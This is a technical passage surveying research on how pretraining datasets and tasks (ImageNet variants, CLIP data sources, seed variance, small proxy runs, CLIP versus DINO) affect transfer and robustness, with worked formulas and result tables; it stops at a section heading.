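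In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) used a language model to rewrite programs that generate synthetic pretraining data. Their search left networks with between 15,000 and 55,000 steps of pretraining, so they compared the programs by pretraining a new network on each for exactly 60,000 steps and then fine-tuning all the new networks in the same way.

Comparing datasets under the same training settings may not be fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on a filtered web corpus and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original corpus did better at one learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), but the ranking reversed at a slightly higher one.

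They explain the reversal with a single training step. For a learning rate η, the change in validation loss is approximately

−ηa + η²c/2

where a measures how well the training gradient aligns with the validation gradient, and c measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the step. Suppose that dataset A has a = 10 and c = 100, while dataset B has a = 8 and c = 20. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.095 and B by 0.079. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.5 and B by 0.7.

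A thorough way to compare pretraining datasets is to tune the training settings separately for each one, with the same amount of tuning, and compare the best results. Wang and colleagues also propose a method that needs less compute: training small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, the ranking from these small models correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from separately tuned models of 1 billion parameters. Both rankings used validation loss, so the result does not show that the small models also rank datasets correctly by robustness.

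### Variation between runs

Two runs of the same training recipe can produce different models, because the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. On test sentences from MNLI, the dataset used for fine-tuning, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

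They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to show whether a model relies on simple shortcuts. In one category, the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it, as in the earlier example of the lawyer and the judge. Accuracy in this category ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs that swapped subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

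D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images, 0.2 on ObjectNet and 2.4 on heavily pixelated images. The variation between seeds therefore depends on the shift, so a small spread on one test is little evidence of a small spread on another.

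The random seed used in pretraining can also affect test results. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT with five different seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times. They compared the variation between the five groups with the variation within them, using an F statistic that would be about 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. The statistic was 4.95 on HANS and 25.1 on one test with misspelled words. With 20 models per group, these values imply that the pretraining seed contributed about a fifth as much variance as fine-tuning did on HANS, and about 1.2 times as much on the misspelled sentences.

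A study with one pretraining run per dataset can't separate the effect of the dataset from the effect of the pretraining seed, however many times it repeats the fine-tuning. Suppose that the standard deviation across fine-tuning runs is 12 points, and that the variance across pretraining runs is a fifth of the variance across fine-tuning runs. The average of 100 fine-tuned models from a single pretraining run then has a standard error of 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 points for 20 models from each of five pretraining runs.

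Some of the variation between runs comes from the test set's finite size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, which would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The smaller model's runs therefore differed mostly in which test examples they happened to get right, while the larger model's runs differed in quality.

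### How many runs a comparison needs

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of runs for each of two choices as

n ≈ 16 s²/d²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of finding such a difference at the usual 5% significance level. For s = 12, as in the HANS category above, a difference of 10 points needs 23 runs per choice and one of 5 points needs 92. For s = 2.4, as with the pixelated images, a difference of 5 points needs about 4 runs and one of 2 points needs 23. The rule is slightly optimistic when n is small, so it is wise to add a run or two.

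When the choice concerns pretraining, each of these runs needs its own pretraining, and s has to include the variation from both stages. In a two-by-two design, detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and includes the noise of both.

Saved checkpoints from a single run are a poor substitute for more seeds because they share their initial weights and most of their training history. Their spread measures how much the score fluctuates from step to step around one solution, not whether another seed would have led to a different one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites evidence that McCoy and colleagues' 100 models fall into two groups, one that uses syntax and one that relies on word overlap, and that these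 groups lie in separate low-error regions of weight space. Late checkpoints from one run would probably all lie in the same region, so they might score within a point of each other even if another seed scored 30 points lower.

Averaging checkpoints still helps remove step-to-step noise. Magnusson and colleagues average the last 10% of checkpoints when they fit trends in the loss, but they use separate training runs to measure variation between seeds.

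### A head start or a lasting bias

A pretrained network may score higher because it reaches the same solution sooner or because it reaches a different one. A comparison after brief fine-tuning cannot distinguish the two. The table shows He and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 on COCO at increasing training lengths. The scores are average precision, a measure of how accurately the network finds objects.

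| Passes through COCO | Random weights | ImageNet weights | Advantage of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 3.5 |
| 36 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| 48 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 0.2 |
| 72 | 41.3 | 41.1 | −0.2 |

Stopping the comparison after 24 passes, which is enough for the pretrained network, would have shown a 3.5-point advantage from pretraining. With more training, the randomly initialized network caught up. It did so even when trained on only 10,000 images, scoring 25.9 against the pretrained network's 26.0.

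With 1,000 training images, the network trained from random weights did not catch up with the pretrained one. It scored about 3.5 on new images, or 5.4 after its own search for better settings, while the pretrained network scored 9.9. Both reached a similar training loss, so the gap reflects an inductive bias and not just faster learning. Pretraining without labels may also leave a more lasting advantage than pretraining with them. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) reports scores after 72 passes through the training data of 41.4 from random weights, 41.9 from ImageNet labels and as much as 42.8 from a method that learns by matching different views of the same image.

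Gu and colleagues' results look more like a head start. After 2,000 fine-tuning steps, their best programs had perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 0.78 to 1.55 points lower than the alternatives, but after 20,000 steps the difference was only 0.06 to 0.14.

Another way to express a head start is in units of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained language models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code. They define the effective data transferred, D_T, as the amount of extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss. When Python data were scarce, they found

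D_T ≈ 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or some 475 times the fine-tuning data. (The measured curve for this case gives a factor of about 1,000, so the formula is only a rough guide to a single model.) With ten times as much Python, the factor falls to about 72.

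When there was plenty of Python data for fine-tuning, the smallest models performed worse if they had been pretrained than if they were trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest that the pretrained weights were a poor starting point that the models had trouble recovering from. They did not test whether better fine-tuning settings would have removed the problem.

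*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) extends the approach with a formula for the loss after pretraining on an amount p and fine-tuning on an amount f:

L(p, f) = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

G is the transfer gap, which limits how much further pretraining can help, and E is the loss that no amount of data removes. As f grows, the loss approaches E whatever the value of p, so the formula implies that enough fine-tuning data would cancel every benefit of pretraining. This may describe the loss on ordinary test data well, but it doesn't determine which of several equally good solutions the network has learned.

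Models with the same pretraining loss can differ in downstream accuracy. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated text from known probability rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible pretraining loss and train until the models nearly reached it. Training for longer and using larger networks both improved downstream accuracy while leaving this loss almost unchanged. Adding a training objective designed to damage downstream performance also left the loss almost unchanged, but lowered accuracy.

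Liu and colleagues found that among models with the same pretraining loss, downstream accuracy was strongly correlated with flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They also prove that ordinary training with small random batches favours flat solutions. These results show that models with equal pretraining loss can transfer differently, so equal loss doesn't prove that two models have learned the same thing. The datasets were simplified, though, and most tests involved no distribution shift, so the results provide little evidence about robustness.

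To tell whether pretraining gives a model a head start or a lasting bias, researchers should fine-tune both models until their scores stop improving, tune the settings for each, and repeat this with several amounts of downstream data. Even if the models reach similar scores on ordinary test data, researchers should also test them on conflicting features or shifted inputs, because McCoy and colleagues found that models with similar ordinary scores can differ on such tests. Kaiming He and colleagues tested their detectors only on ordinary images from the same collection as the training images, so their long training runs don't show that the bias from ImageNet had disappeared.

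### Small trial runs

Few groups can afford to pretrain several large models for each condition they want to compare, so developers often compare datasets on small models and assume that the ranking will hold for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested this assumption with 25 text datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and 3 random seeds. They planned to train every model on 100 tokens per parameter, but stopped the repeat runs below the largest size a quarter of the way through. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave small models the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks also did so for the largest models.

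Comparing datasets by training models with 150 million parameters identified the better one in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. These models used only about 2% of the compute of the largest models. With 25 datasets, this method would still get about 60 of the 300 pairs wrong. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

How well small models ranked the pretraining datasets varied greatly between benchmarks. Tiny models gave useful rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but even models near full size hardly did on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Rankings were more reliable when scores varied widely between datasets but not between random seeds. On several benchmarks, it also helped to score small models by the probability they assigned to the right answer instead of by whether they chose it.

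The largest models are also an imperfect standard. For some datasets, their scores on most benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds. By the rule of thumb above, a comparison with three seeds and that much variation can reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more. The models also used the same learning rate for every dataset at each size, a practice that Wang and colleagues criticise.

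The 80% figure applies to accuracy. None of the ten benchmarks measures performance under a stated distribution shift, so *DataDecide* does not show that small models can rank datasets by robustness. Where accuracy under shift rises linearly with ordinary accuracy, as in many of Miller and colleagues' tests, a ranking by ordinary accuracy might also hold under shift. But on HANS, D'Amour and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between a model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy on the shortcut tests. Preferences can also change with scale, so a trial with models like Warstadt and colleagues' smaller ones could have missed the grammatical preference of the public RoBERTa. Because Magnusson and colleagues released their models, others can run robustness tests on them without new pretraining, though the results will be useful only if the small models score above chance.

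## Comparing pretraining datasets

Researchers have tested which properties of an image dataset matter by altering a single dataset, most often ImageNet, and pretraining a new network on each version.

### The number of images

*What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) pretrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on altered versions of ImageNet and then fine-tuned it. The main downstream task was finding objects from 20 classes in photographs from PASCAL, a standard detection dataset, scored by mean average precision.

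| Pretraining data | Detection score |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, about 1,000 images per class | 58.3 |
| 500 images per class | 57.0 |
| 250 images per class | 54.6 |
| All images, with 127 broad labels | 55.5 |
| ImageNet without the 229 classes that match PASCAL's | 57.8 |
| Places, a collection of scenes | 53.8 |
| None (random weights) | 41.3 |

Pretraining AlexNet on all of ImageNet raised its score 17 points above that of a network starting from random weights, though the random-weights score comes from other researchers' work. Using half the images reduced this gain by 1.3 points, and using a quarter reduced it by 3.7. AlexNet is small by later standards, and Huh and colleagues warn that a deeper network might make better use of the extra images.

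Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked similar questions about robustness, rather than transfer, in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They used the wildlife-camera photographs on which Miller and colleagues had found a separate, higher line for models pretrained on ImageNet. The task is to identify 182 animal species, and the shifted test uses photographs from cameras in new places. Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained several convolutional architectures on parts of ImageNet or of iNaturalist, a collection of plant, animal and fungus photographs. They then fine-tuned every network on the same 129,809 camera images and checked how high its line was.

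Pretraining on more images raised effective robustness. Networks pretrained on 5,000 images and then fine-tuned were about as robust as networks trained from random weights. With 25,000 pretraining images, about a fifth the size of the fine-tuning set, they were clearly more robust, whichever dataset the images came from.

Ramanujan and colleagues list 90 passes through the data for every pretraining source. If that includes the small subsets, a network pretrained on 25,000 images also took about one-fiftieth as many training steps as one pretrained on all of ImageNet. Some of the apparent effect of the amount of data could then come from shorter training.

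### Classes, label detail and variety within a class

Huh and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings, to merge ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 127 broader ones without removing any images. Pretraining with the broader labels lowered their detection score by 2.8 points. The network could still tell many of the original classes apart. When they classified images by their nearest neighbours in its features, accuracy on the original classes was only about 15% lower than with a network trained on those classes.

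Robustness also declined slowly as Ramanujan and colleagues merged the 1,000 labels into fewer classes. It dropped slightly at 232 labels, did not drop further at 85 or 37, and dropped again at 17. Networks pretrained with five labels were still significantly more robust than networks trained from scratch.

A pretraining dataset of a fixed size can have more classes or more images per class. Huh and colleagues report a detection score of 54.8 for 250 classes of 1,000 images each and 52.5 for 1,000 classes of 250 images each. But elsewhere they give 54.6 for what appears to be the same 1,000-class set-up, which would nearly eliminate the gap. With 500,000 images, the two choices scored 57.1 and 57.0. Ramanujan and colleagues found no difference in robustness between the two choices with either 60,000 or 300,000 images.

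They also varied the images within each class. In one experiment, they used 16 broad categories as labels, such as "dog", each made up of 12 ImageNet classes, such as individual breeds. They drew each label's images from 4, 8 or all 12 of these classes, keeping the total number of images fixed. The lines for the three versions were nearly the same. A similar experiment on iNaturalist had the same result.

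This reduces variety only mildly, because photos of four dog breeds, taken by many people in many places, still vary widely in pose, lighting and background. Ramanujan and colleagues note that the result would not hold in an extreme case, such as a dataset that repeats one image.

### The source of the images

CLIP's early results suggested that something in its training had made it much more robust than ImageNet classifiers. Possible explanations included its 400 million training images, its use of captions instead of labels, its contrastive loss (which draws the features of matching images and captions together and pushes others apart), and its use of text prompts to classify test images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

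To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. This text contained the name of the image's class in 94% of cases. They trained one ResNet-50 on the images and text with CLIP's method, and another on the same images with class labels.

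The caption-trained network reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7%, but both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but did not improve effective robustness. The caption-trained network scored only 2.7% on sketches, and accuracy on some shifted sets was so low that a small benefit from captions could have gone unnoticed.

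A second experiment used YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr images. CLIP trained on YFCC does show high effective robustness compared with ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues took a network pretrained on about 15 million YFCC images without their captions. They searched the captions for ImageNet class names to label 1.7 million images, then fine-tuned the network on these as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

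They also varied the text prompts and tested other contrastive methods trained only on ImageNet. Neither the prompts nor the contrastive training explained CLIP's robustness. They concluded that the robustness comes almost entirely from a more diverse set of training images.

The evidence that captions matter little is good, because the comparisons hold the images fixed. Diversity is a less well-supported explanation for the advantage, since YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways and Fang and colleagues did not vary its diversity. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because Fang and colleagues used ImageNet as the only reference, and Shi and colleagues later showed that the ranking of YFCC and ImageNet models can reverse when the reference changes.

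*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compares six web sources of captioned images by training CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 design on them. The sources are YFCC, LAION, Shutterstock (a stock-photo site), RedCaps (from Reddit), Conceptual Captions (from assorted web pages) and a set from Wikipedia, each with 5 to 15 million images.

No source was the most robust on every test. Shutterstock did best on sketches and RedCaps on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others on ImageNet-R. All six sources followed the same line on ImageNetV2, so that test alone would have shown no difference in robustness between them.

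### Mixing sources

Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing two pretraining sources diluted the effective robustness of whichever source was better for a given shift. They trained CLIP on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, then plotted accuracy under shift against standard accuracy. The resulting line lay between the lines for 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images left the line where it was, while varying the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

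Nguyen and colleagues explain this with an extension of Miller and colleagues' simple model. Let θ be the direction that separates the two classes in the training data, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the corresponding directions in the unshifted and shifted tests. After the probit transformation, the slope of the line is

slope = ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ))

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how strong the signal is relative to the noise in each test. The amount of data and the training algorithm affect the top and bottom equally, so they cancel.

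Suppose ρ₁ = ρ₂, θ₁ points along 0°, and θ₂ points along 60°. A source at 10° gives a slope of cos 50°/cos 10° ≈ 0.65, and one at 30° gives a slope of 1. If the two source vectors have the same length, an equal mixture of them points along 20° and gives an intermediate slope of cos 40°/cos 20° ≈ 0.82.

The proof assumes that a network trained on a mixture learns, apart from noise, a weighted average of what it would have learned from each source alone. This rules out the network learning something from the combination that it could not learn from either source. The experiments are therefore better evidence for dilution than the theorem is, though they use at most 30 million images.

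The theorem suggests that one can estimate a mixture's effective robustness by training a model on each source and averaging the models' outputs. In the cases that Nguyen and colleagues tested, including one with all six sources, these averaged models fell on the same line as a single model trained on the mixture. With six training runs, one could in principle predict the effective robustness of all 57 equal mixtures of two or more sources.

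Mixing pretraining sources may be worthwhile even if it dilutes the robustness each one provides. Suppose one source gives 10 points of effective robustness on sketches and none on unusual viewpoints, and another gives the reverse. An equal mixture might give 5 points on each. It would do worse than the better source on each test, but its worst result would be 5 points instead of 0. The mixture could therefore be the better choice, by the worst-case standard of Schölkopf and colleagues, for a developer who does not know which shift to expect.

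### Why studies disagree about quantity and diversity

Ramanujan et al. conclude that the quantity of pretraining data matters most and that its source matters little among natural photographs. Even CLIP models pretrained on up to 400 million captioned images fell on the ImageNet line after fine-tuning on the camera photographs. Fang et al. and Nguyen et al. conclude nearly the opposite. Several differences between the experiments probably explain the disagreement.

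Nguyen and colleagues tested CLIP models without further training, so the models had learned only from their pretraining images. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned every network on the same camera images, which may have reduced the differences between networks pretrained on different sources.

Handling these shifts also requires different information. Any large collection of photographs includes the kinds of variation that a new camera position introduces, but it provides less of the information needed for sketches. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, adding more photographs hardly reduced CLIP's relative disadvantage on renditions.

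"Diversity" means different things in these experiments. Ramanujan et al. varied the number of classes or breeds, using only photographs. Fang et al. and Nguyen et al. varied the data source, which also changed the mixture of styles.

Finally, the experiments cover different ranges of dataset size. Ramanujan and colleagues found that more data helped between 5,000 images and ImageNet's 1.3 million. The benefit seems to level off after that, since the CLIP models lay on the same line as the ImageNet models. Nguyen and colleagues mostly worked with 5 to 15 million images, where more data of the same kind no longer improved effective robustness.

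Both conclusions can be true within the range each one covers. Pretraining on more photographs of almost anything, at least up to about a million, can help a network that will be fine-tuned for new camera positions, but zero-shot recognition of sketches requires sketches, or at least a range of styles, in the pretraining data.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) systematically varies CLIP's training data to study how its breadth affects generalization. It tests the model on unseen domains, such as sketches when the training data had none. It separately tests unseen pairs of a familiar domain and a familiar class, such as a sketched dog for a model trained on sketched cats and photographed dogs.

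Models needed diverse training domains to handle either unseen domains or unseen pairs of class and domain. Surprisingly, they can do worse on unseen pairs than on unseen domains, so training on sketches of other animals may leave a model worse at recognizing sketched dogs than training on no sketches. This may be because the sketch style becomes a spurious feature. If every sketch in training shows a cat, a model can learn that a sketch is probably a cat.

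This complicates the advice to add sketches. The sketches should cover many classes, including those the model will have to recognise in sketch form. Uselis and colleagues' experiments support this, since accuracy on unseen combinations rose with the number of combinations in training.

### Similarity to the downstream task

Evidence is mixed on whether pretraining images should resemble those in the downstream task. When Huh and colleagues removed every ImageNet class that matched one of PASCAL's, the detection score fell by only half a point. Pretraining instead on Places, which is labeled by scene type, lowered the score by 4.5 points.

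Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained networks on either ImageNet's animal classes or its object classes, with about 600,000 images each, and then fine-tuned them to identify wild animals. Pretraining on animals gave slightly higher scores but about the same effective robustness. Stray animals in the object images probably don't explain the similar robustness, since only 1.1% of a sample of images had both animal and object labels. Pretraining on iNaturalist, which has thousands of species, did no better than pretraining on ImageNet.

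ImageNet pretraining helps more on some datasets than on others. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks on 12 datasets and found that ImageNet pretraining helped very little on two small datasets with closely related classes.

Adding unrelated images to the pretraining data can reduce accuracy. Huh and colleagues divided ImageNet into two parts, one with mostly objects and scenes and the other with living things. For each part, they compared a network trained only on that part with a network pretrained on both, whose last layer they then fine-tuned on that part. The network trained on only one part did better in both cases. When they instead fine-tuned all the layers for a long time, pretraining on both parts improved accuracy on the objects and scenes but not on the living things.

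### Finding the classes that help and harm

Dividing a dataset in two is a blunt instrument. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, estimated the effect of every ImageNet class on every image in a downstream dataset. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random and train a ResNet-18 on them from random weights.
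2. Freeze the network's features and train a new linear classifier on the downstream task.
3. For each downstream image, record the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label.
4. Repeat this with new random halves of ImageNet, for a total of 7,540 networks.
5. For each pair of an ImageNet class and a downstream image, calculate the class's influence (defined below).
6. Average each class's influence over all the downstream images, remove the lowest-ranked classes from ImageNet, and pretrain again on the rest to see whether accuracy really improves.

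The influence of class C on image t is

Infl(C → t) = average of f(t; S) when S includes C − average of f(t; S) when S leaves C out

where S is the set of pretraining classes and f is the probability from step 3. Suppose that the networks that saw ostriches give a certain bird a probability of 0.62 on average, and the others give it 0.58. The influence of "ostrich" on that bird is then 0.04.

Removing one of ImageNet's more than 100 dog breeds would hardly matter while the others remain, so random halves are used even though removing one class at a time would be simpler. With random halves, each network also provides information about all 1,000 classes. Because the halves are random, the other classes balance out on average when networks with and without a given class are compared. The method is thus an intervention on the pretraining data, in the sense of the 2021 proposal.

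Every network was pretrained on exactly 500 classes, so leaving one out meant including another, and the influence score compares a class with an average replacement. A negative score therefore does not by itself mean that a class does harm, which makes the last step essential. The table shows some of the results as percentage accuracy, averaged over 10 runs. The last column is for networks pretrained only on the classes that WordNet links to the downstream labels.

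| Downstream dataset | All of ImageNet | Worst classes removed | Related classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4 | 61.5 | 55.2 |
| Pets | 83.4 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 50.2 | 51.3 | – |
| Birds (Birdsnap) | 38.4 | 39.2 | 26.7 |
| Cars | 39.6 | 40.6 | 21.7 |
| Flowers | 82.9 | 82.9 | – |

Some classes therefore reduce transfer, though mostly only slightly. Jain and colleagues tried removing different numbers of classes and reported the best result for each dataset, which inflates the gains somewhat. On two of the other four datasets, aircraft and Caltech-101, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

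Pretraining on related classes alone was usually much worse than pretraining on all of ImageNet. It worked for pets, probably because ImageNet has many dog breeds. For cars it nearly halved the accuracy, which suggests that a network needs many classes besides the relevant ones to learn good features.

The influences also help explain individual errors. The networks often mistook one CIFAR-10 dog for a horse, and ImageNet's "sorrel horse" class had a strong negative influence on that image. Networks pretrained without the class labelled the dog correctly more often. Jain and colleagues also adapted the method to measure the influence of single ImageNet images. The most helpful images were often copies of downstream test images, so the networks had seen part of the test set during pretraining. The most harmful were typically mislabelled or misleading, such as an image of a flying lawnmower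 that reduced accuracy on a similarly shaped aeroplane.

These figures are for frozen features and ordinary test images. Fine-tuning all the layers might undo some of the harm, as it did for one half of Huh and colleagues' divided ImageNet. Researchers could record the probabilities on shifted images instead, which would show which classes affect robustness. The main obstacle is computing time. Each small network took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so all 7,540 needed some 3,800 hours, and repeating this with a large modern model would take far too long.

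### Label quality and filtering

Clean labels seem to matter less than one might expect, though mislabelled images can do harm. Experts checked iNaturalist's labels but not ImageNet's, yet the two datasets led to similar robustness. Nguyen and colleagues found that carefully curated sources such as Wikipedia did not necessarily do better than sources with minimal filtering.

When Fang and colleagues replaced the Flickr text with cleaner captions, using a simple template containing only the class name, CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, but its effective robustness did not improve. Keeping only English captions reduced accuracy from 31.5% to 26.5%, but it also removed a fifth of the images, so the comparison doesn't show whether English captions are better or worse for training.

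Filters can use an existing model to judge quality. The LAION team used CLIP to compare each image with its text and discarded pairs whose similarity was below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that such a filter can improve robustness in a simple theoretical model. If the existing model is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data, and the filter favours examples that agree with the existing model, the slope for the filtered data moves towards the existing model's slope but never beyond it.

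They acknowledge that nobody had checked the main condition for LAION, which is that CLIP is more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered web pages. In their theoretical model, filtering data with an existing classifier can make a new one at most as robust as the existing one. A real network might exceed this limit, since the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

### Generated images that imitate photographs

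A developer who needs more images could also generate them. Ramanujan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to produce 150,000 pictures of ImageNet's classes from 80 prompts per class. Pretraining on these made models about as robust to images from new wildlife cameras as pretraining on 150,000 real photographs. With a million images, the generated set gave slightly less robustness than the real one. Abstract fractal patterns helped much less than either, so a natural appearance seems to matter when the cameras change.

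In *Low-Biased General Annotated Dataset Generation*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to generate images that improve on real photographs. They argue that networks learn shortcuts from accidental regularities in ImageNet, such as a typical background for each class. To avoid these, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion using only the class names. One part of the training objective rewarded images whose CLIP features matched the text for their class, another made the features of the whole set resemble those of the class names, and a third kept the picture quality high.

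They then pretrained a small vision transformer on each of several datasets with ImageNet's classes and measured its average accuracy on eight downstream datasets.

| Pretraining images | ImageNet accuracy | Average downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet | 78.7% | 72.3% |
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 46.6% | 69.9% |
| RealFake, an earlier generated set | 72.3% | 70.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues' set | 46.3% | 74.4% |

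Pretraining on the new dataset gave the best transfer, although the resulting network was far worse at recognising real ImageNet photographs. Kornblith and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and transfer with frozen features, but all their networks were pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy evidently predicts transfer much less well when the pretraining data vary.

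About half of the average gain comes from one dataset, SUN397, where the score rose from 57.2% to 66.0%. On pets, real photographs were still better, at 90.2% against 88.6%. The averages measure transfer and do not show whether the network is more robust.

It is also doubtful that the generated set has little bias in general. The method treats CLIP's text features as a nearly unbiased standard, but CLIP loses accuracy on the unusual animal photographs in CounterAnimal. Stable Diffusion and CLIP also learned from very large collections of captioned images, so the generated images may carry information that ImageNet lacks. To find out whether generation itself helps, researchers would need to compare the generated set with an equal number of real photographs chosen from the generator's training data.

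## Comparing pretraining tasks on the same data

To isolate the effect of the pretraining task, researchers keep the images fixed and change what the network has to predict. For example, a network can learn to predict the label "dog" from a photograph, match the photograph with its caption, or fill in a hidden part of the image.

### How the main tasks work

A network is invariant to a change in its input if the change does not alter its features. Different pretraining tasks reward different invariances.

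- In supervised pretraining, the network gives each possible label a probability, and the loss is −log of the correct label's probability. This rewards ignoring whatever does not help to separate the labels.
- In contrastive pretraining, the network sees two altered views of each image, such as two crops with different colours. The loss draws the features of the two views together and pushes those of other images away, which rewards invariance to the alterations. SimCLR is a well-known example.
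- In self-distillation, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that sees a different view. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINO works this way, and it also rewards invariance to the alterations. DINOv2 adds a loss on masked patches.
- In masked prediction, the network fills in hidden patches from the visible ones. A masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts the missing pixels, so it needs colour, texture and position and has little reason to become invariant to any of them.
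- In image-caption pretraining, the network matches images with their captions. CLIP does this with a contrastive loss, which rewards keeping what captions mention and ignoring the rest.

For a view a with partner a⁺, the usual contrastive loss is

loss = −log[exp(sim(a, a⁺)/τ) / Σ_b exp(sim(a, b)/τ)]

where sim is the similarity of two feature vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the partner and the views of other images. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the partner of a red square is the same square repainted blue. A network that relies on colour might give the partner a similarity of 0.4 and two other images 0.3 and 0.1, for a loss of 0.35. Raising the partner's similarity to 0.9 would cut the loss to 0.003. Without repainting, the network could find the partner by colour alone, since two crops of one image usually share their colours.

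### CLIP and DINO on ten million images

The original CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images and the original DINO from ImageNet's 1.28 million. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained both from scratch on the same 10 million web images, with the same vision transformer and learning rate and 20 passes through the data. DINO received only the images, without the captions. The table shows linear-probe accuracy in percent.

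| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Flowers | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images for CIFAR-10) | 82.8 | 86.0 |

CLIP's clearest advantage was on cars and birds. Web captions often name a car's model or a bird's species, which probably helps. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine distinctions in general, but DINO did slightly better than CLIP on flowers.

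The tasks made little difference on the last two tests, which measure robustness. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions did not explain CLIP's robustness, but the evidence is weak because ImageNetV2 also showed little difference between Nguyen and colleagues' six web sources. Tests with sketches or unusual viewpoints might have shown a difference between the two networks.

The researchers also looked for pairs of images that one network represented as similar and the other did not. CLIP tended to group images by the type of object or the words written in them, and DINO by colour and style. They then connected each network to a language model and tested the combinations on 20 sets of questions about images. On two sets that require reading text in images, CLIP scored 47.5% and DINO 40.0%. The gaps on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts were all 0.3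 points or less.

The match is imperfect because the shared learning rate may suit one task better and DINO usually processes several crops of each image, which takes more computation.

### Two billion images and larger networks

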